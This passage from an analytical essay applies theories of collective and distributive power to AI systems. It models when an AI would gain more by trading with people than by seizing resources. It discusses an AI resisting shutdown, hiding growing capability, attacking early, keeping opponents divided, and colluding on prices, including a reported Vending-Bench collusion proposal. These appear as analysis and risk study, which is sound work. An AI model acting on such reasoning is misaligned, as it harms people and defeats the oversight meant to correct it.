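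The American sociologist Talcott Parsons built a theory on that possibility. He described power as the capacity to make people keep binding obligations that serve collective goals, with penalties for those who refuse. If a town learns to collect its taxes reliably, it can build a bridge that no resident could have built alone, without anyone having to lose power. Michael Mann adopted Parsons's distinction between collective and distributive power in *Societies as organized power networks*, the opening chapter of his 1986 history of power. Collective power is what members of a group can achieve together but not apart. Distributive power is the power of one party over another, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The workshop owner raised collective power when she moved the benches, and she used distributive power when she talked the joiners out of their lunch hour.

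Getting people to act differently isn't always distributive power. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power this way: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Read points out that good teachers have power in this sense over their pupils, who lose nothing by it.

The sociologist Anthony Giddens objected that Parsons's definition of power ignores how people who make binding decisions often serve particular groups. If the mayor puts the bridge next to his own farm, the town can do something new, but he also benefits at the expense of residents who needed the bridge elsewhere.

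Mann thought the two kinds of power usually grow together. People with a common goal need someone to divide the work and check on it. Whoever does this is in touch with everybody, while the rest know mainly the people they work beside. Mann thought this helps explain why the many so often submit to the few. They may outnumber their rulers and resent them, but they are "organizationally outflanked", meaning that they have no organization of their own and live inside one that the rulers control.

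Suppose 1,000 miners want higher wages, and the owner would give in if 600 of them stopped work. A miner who stops alone loses her job, so she needs to know that 599 others will join her. But each of them would rather let somebody else take the risk, since everyone gets the raise if the strike succeeds. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that this temptation to free-ride is stronger in larger groups. Miners may therefore keep working even when they are very unhappy. The owner doesn't have this problem, because he already has foremen, a payroll and a list of names. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff's summary of Mann's work, adds that classes without property have usually found it very hard to organize, so open class conflict has been important only in certain periods of Western history.

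An AI could help either the miners or the mine's owner. A program that let miners pledge to strike only if 599 others did the same would remove much of the difficulty of coordinating a strike. If the owner ran the program, he could use it to find out which miners were willing to strike and dismiss them.

### How shared gains turn into control

Each of the five families of social techniques can raise both kinds of power.

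| Family | What everyone involved can gain | What one side can gain at others' expense |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Quicker agreement on a plan that suits them all | Votes, money or obedience that better-informed people would refuse |
| Contracts | Trades that neither party would otherwise risk | A larger share of the gains, or terms that tie the other party down |
| Management practices | More output from the same work | Closer control of workers, who become easier to replace |
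| Institutional design | Rules that reward useful effort and honest information | Rules that favour whoever wrote them |
| Coordination mechanisms | Fewer clashes and less wasted effort | A united front against outsiders |

Control of a shared system can improve coordination and give power over others at the same time. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, leaders who could assign puzzles left fewer of them unassigned but also made the distribution of energy more unequal. Whether a useful technique turns into power over others depends largely on who has access to it, how much people rely on it, and whether they can leave.

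By its thousandth deal, the malaria agent would know which clauses village councils tend to give away, while each council would be negotiating for the first time. Both sides would still gain, because the village would get its nets, but the agent could get most of the concessions. If every council had an AI negotiator with the same experience, the agent would lose this advantage, and the contract would prevent disputes just as well.

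An arrangement that starts out fair can still create dependence. Suppose the agent schedules staff for the local clinics so well that they stop employing schedulers. In the first year, the clinics could easily return to the old system. Five years later, nobody there remembers how it worked, and the agent could demand something in return for continuing, even if its scheduling method has not changed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in radiology. In its scenario, junior doctors learn to read scans with an AI's annotations, senior doctors lose practice, and both come to miss the errors that the AI misses.

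One party can demand less when the other can leave. If a council can get nets from another supplier for 10 extra hours of work, the agent can raise its price by at most 10 hours before the council switches. If the other supplier closes, the agent can demand almost as much as the nets are worth to the council. Coordination mechanisms create a particular risk of this kind of dependence because they become more useful as more people join, which makes it harder to manage without them. For example, the operator of a market that every buyer uses can raise its fees even if no seller was forced to join.

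Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, thinks collective power came first in human societies and large-scale distributive power much later. In small hunting and gathering societies, leaders who tried to exploit their positions usually failed, because other members gossiped about them, shunned them or even killed them. Followers could also move to another group. Men, however, often used the same organizations to exclude or subjugate women. According to Domhoff, Mann explains the change by arguing that farming on flooded river land near useful trading partners "caged" populations. The members of these larger societies gained a great deal of collective power, but lost the ability to replace the people who ran them.

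An AI could acquire the same sort of position without seeking it, by running something that people came to need. Whether it would seek one depends on what it would gain.

### A contest and a contract

Suppose two companies use AI agents to lobby for a licence worth 100, which only one of them can have. Each agent's chance of winning is its effectiveness times its effort, as a share of the total for both. For the first agent, this is

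p₁ = a₁·x₁ / (a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂)

Here a is effectiveness and x is effort, measured in the same units as the prize. Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) made this kind of model standard in economics, comparing it to a lottery in which players buy as many tickets as they like. Jack Hirshleifer extended the approach to fighting and theft. He treated the ways people turn effort into victory as a technology, and titled one paper *The Technology of Conflict as an Economic Activity* (1991).

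If the agents are equally effective, each does best by spending 25 when its rival also spends 25. It then wins half the time and nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average, compared with about 24.4 if it spent 20 and about 24.5 if it spent 30. Together they use up 50 competing for a licence worth 100.

Now suppose one agent finds a way to lobby twice as effectively. Each side then does best by spending 22.2. The better lobbyist wins two times out of three and nets 44.4 on average, while its rival nets 11.1. If the rival also doubles its effectiveness, both return to spending 25 and netting 25. The licence is worth 100 throughout, so the better method adds no value, though it reduces total spending on lobbying until the rival catches up.

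Each agent still has a reason to develop the method. Suppose developing it takes 10 units of effort. The table shows each agent's net result, with the first agent's listed first.

| | Second agent keeps the old method | Second agent develops the new one |
|---|---|---|
| First agent keeps the old method | 25 and 25 | 11.1 and 34.4 |
| First agent develops the new one | 34.4 and 11.1 | 15 and 15 |

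Each agent nets more by developing the new method, whatever its rival does, so both develop it and end up with 15 instead of 25. An agent can therefore have a private reason to improve a technique that makes everyone involved worse off. This reason weakens if the rivals can agree to stop and can check that both have stopped.

Something similar happened in medieval warfare. According to Domhoff's summary of Mann, infantry with spears learned to fight in disciplined close formation, and between 1302 and 1315 they defeated mounted knights in a series of battles. The nobles turned to kings for standing armies of foot soldiers. Artillery followed, and an arms race began in which only states with large armies survived. The new formation was mainly a social technique, since spears were very old. It gave the infantry an advantage only until their opponents organized foot soldiers too.

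A very large advantage, by contrast, leads to much less conflict than there is between equals, because the weaker side makes little effort to compete. If one lobbyist is ten times as effective as the other, each spends only 8.3, and the stronger side nets 82.6 while the weaker nets 0.8. An AI that dominated everyone around it could therefore look more peaceful than several AIs that kept one another in check.

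A contract can instead create gains for both sides to share. Suppose a seller can supply computing time at a cost of 50, and the time is worth 150 to the pi-calculating agent. Without an enforceable contract, neither wants to go first, so they don't trade. With one, they trade and gain 100 in total. At a price of 100, each side gains 50, or 40 if each spends 10 on drawing up the contract.

The contract doesn't determine the price, though. Any price between 50 and 150 leaves both parties better off than no trade, so they now have a gain of 100 to compete over. If they haggled as hard as the two equal lobbyists, they would each spend 25 and net 25. The contract raises their collective power, but it also gives each a reason to seek distributive power over the other. An agent that expects to make many such deals has reason to improve both its contracts and its haggling, but only better contracts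 reliably benefit the people it deals with.

### Reasons to expect cooperation

Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research programme on AI systems that cooperate well with people and with one another in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). One hope is that such systems would escape situations like the lobbying contest, where everyone does badly even though each acts sensibly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds that cooperating AIs could act together to restrain one that seeks power. They would use collective power to limit another agent's distributive power, as members of small societies did with would-be rulers.

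*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* concedes that agents who cooperate better can harm those they leave out. Learning to cooperate may also teach agents to deceive or coerce, since an agent that understands what another wants can use that knowledge to help or threaten it. Collusion is the clearest example of cooperation that harms outsiders. Suppose two sellers pay 8 for each item. When they compete, the price is 10 and they sell 100 items, for a total profit of 200. If they agree to charge 12 and sell 90, their profit rises to 360. Buyers pay 180 more for those 90 items, and the people who stop buying lose perhaps another 10. The sellers gain 160 and the buyers lose 190. This would count as skilled cooperation if one looked only at the sellers. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed this kind of arrangement to its competitors in Vending-Bench.

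The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also cooperated well with one another. We therefore can't tell from a general ability to cooperate whether people will benefit.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think the law could give AIs a reason to include humans when they coordinate. They consider AIs that can do most human work, carry out long-term plans, and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system has reason to resist, which gives the company and the government reason to try harder. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side would probably do best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would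 prefer peace. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the computer users who kept their disks closed.

Several obvious remedies fail in this analysis. Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little, because it already expects the company to switch it off. A legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily would be hard for the AI to rely on, since people could withdraw it later, and it would benefit the AI only by taking something from people. A pact not to attack each other would also fail, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it in court.

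Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. People could then promise an AI computing time in return for, say, a cancer treatment, and a court could enforce the promise. Each deal would be small, but there might be billions of them, and either side would lose all future deals if it destroyed the other. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it from fraud or violence. On this view, it would be good if advanced AIs wanted better contracts.

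The proposal works only if people have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think people will for longer than many expect, partly because of comparative advantage, but Yudkowsky's point about horses counts against this too.

### Reasons to expect control

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform people at important tasks. He argues that such a system may seek power over people if its objectives differ from what its designers intended, because power helps with so many objectives. Turner and colleagues' theorem is one attempt to express part of this idea mathematically. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

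Salib and Goldstein cite a later version of Carlsmith's argument to explain why AIs with the wrong goals would have reasons to misbehave. They accept much of his account of the danger, but unlike those who hold the more pessimistic view, they think ordinary trade could make peace worth more to the AI than victory.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that such a peace would last. It argues that training could unintentionally produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would have reason to do well in training and then to be useful to people, because that would be the best way to gain influence while they could still correct it. It might stop cooperating only during a war, a large cyberattack or some other crisis in which people could no longer recover control. Before then, it would improve its contracts and its management for years, and people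 would benefit from it and come to depend on it, as the clinics came to depend on the malaria agent's schedules.

An AI that prefers trade and one that is waiting for a better opportunity would both behave well while they were weak, so a long record of fair dealing is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability alone won't make AI systems cooperate. Developers mostly train and test these systems on tasks that don't react to them, such as fixed sets of questions, but a system in use deals with people, institutions and other AIs that change their behaviour in response. Trivedi and colleagues imagine rival booking systems in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. Each system does what its owner wanted, but restaurants that are officially full end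 up with empty tables, and smarter booking systems might only produce this result sooner.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition weeds out uncooperative systems only under certain conditions. Partners have to meet repeatedly, recognize one another and be able to punish cheating, and all this has to work before the damage becomes too great. Markets also need clear rights, cheap transactions and limited harm to third parties. AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain an agent with a bad reputation or deploy it through a shell company. In one experiment they mention, language-model agents did learn to cooperate, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identifiable partners and fixed rules.

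Their paper argues for a position and presents no new experiment. It also relies on the idea that exploiting others is self-defeating because they adapt. For example, diners can stop using a booking system that leaves them without a table. But exploitation could succeed if an AI were strong enough to prevent people from responding, or fast enough to finish before they did.

### What would decide between them

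Whether an AI does better by trading or taking depends on how strong it is, how long the dealings will last, whether others keep their promises, and what each method costs. A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Suppose trade with people is worth g a year to an AI, and that after each year there is a chance q that the trade ends for good. Trade is then worth g/q on average. If the AI attacks instead, it has a chance p of seizing resources worth V. Otherwise it gets nothing, and it loses c in the fighting either way. It does better by trading if

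g/q > p·V − c

The first row of the table uses the invented values g = 10, q = 5%, p = 50%, V = 300 and c = 50. Each later row changes one part of the situation.

| Situation | Value of trading | Value of taking | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 200 | 100 | Trading |
| Relative strength: the AI wins 90% of the time and loses only 20 in the fighting | 200 | 250 | Taking |
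| Repeated dealings: a 20% chance each year that trade ends | 50 | 100 | Taking |
| Enforcement: people keep only 40% of their promises, and the rest bring nothing | 80 | 100 | Taking |
| Gains from trade: what people offer is worth only 3 a year | 60 | 100 | Taking |

Contract rights would help most with enforcement and repeated dealings. They could also make penalties work, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but mainly against an AI with a substantial chance of losing. Suppose the AI owns property worth 120 and forfeits it if an attack fails. With the starting values, this lowers the value of attacking from 100 to 40. For the stronger AI in the second row, which fails only one time in ten, it lowers the value from 250 to 238, still more than the 200 it would get from trade. Ordinary contracts have the same limit, because a court can enforce them only if it can make the losing party pay.

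Expected changes in strength can matter as much as present strength. If people foresee that an AI will move from the first row to the second within five years, they have reason to disable it now, and an AI that foresees this has reason to attack early or hide how capable it is becoming. Better contracts for computing time wouldn't solve this. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests that other AIs might, if together they were strong enough to defend whichever side was attacked. But they would have to prefer helping people to sharing the attacker's gains.

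The cooperative view is right if people, courts and other AIs can ensure that every AI, for as long as they deal with it, profits more from trading than from taking what others have. An AI would then gain by offering contracts that others want to sign. The controlling view is right if some AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, can become strong enough to take what people have before anyone can organize to stop it. Until then, such an AI would have a strong reason to get better at keeping its opponents divided.
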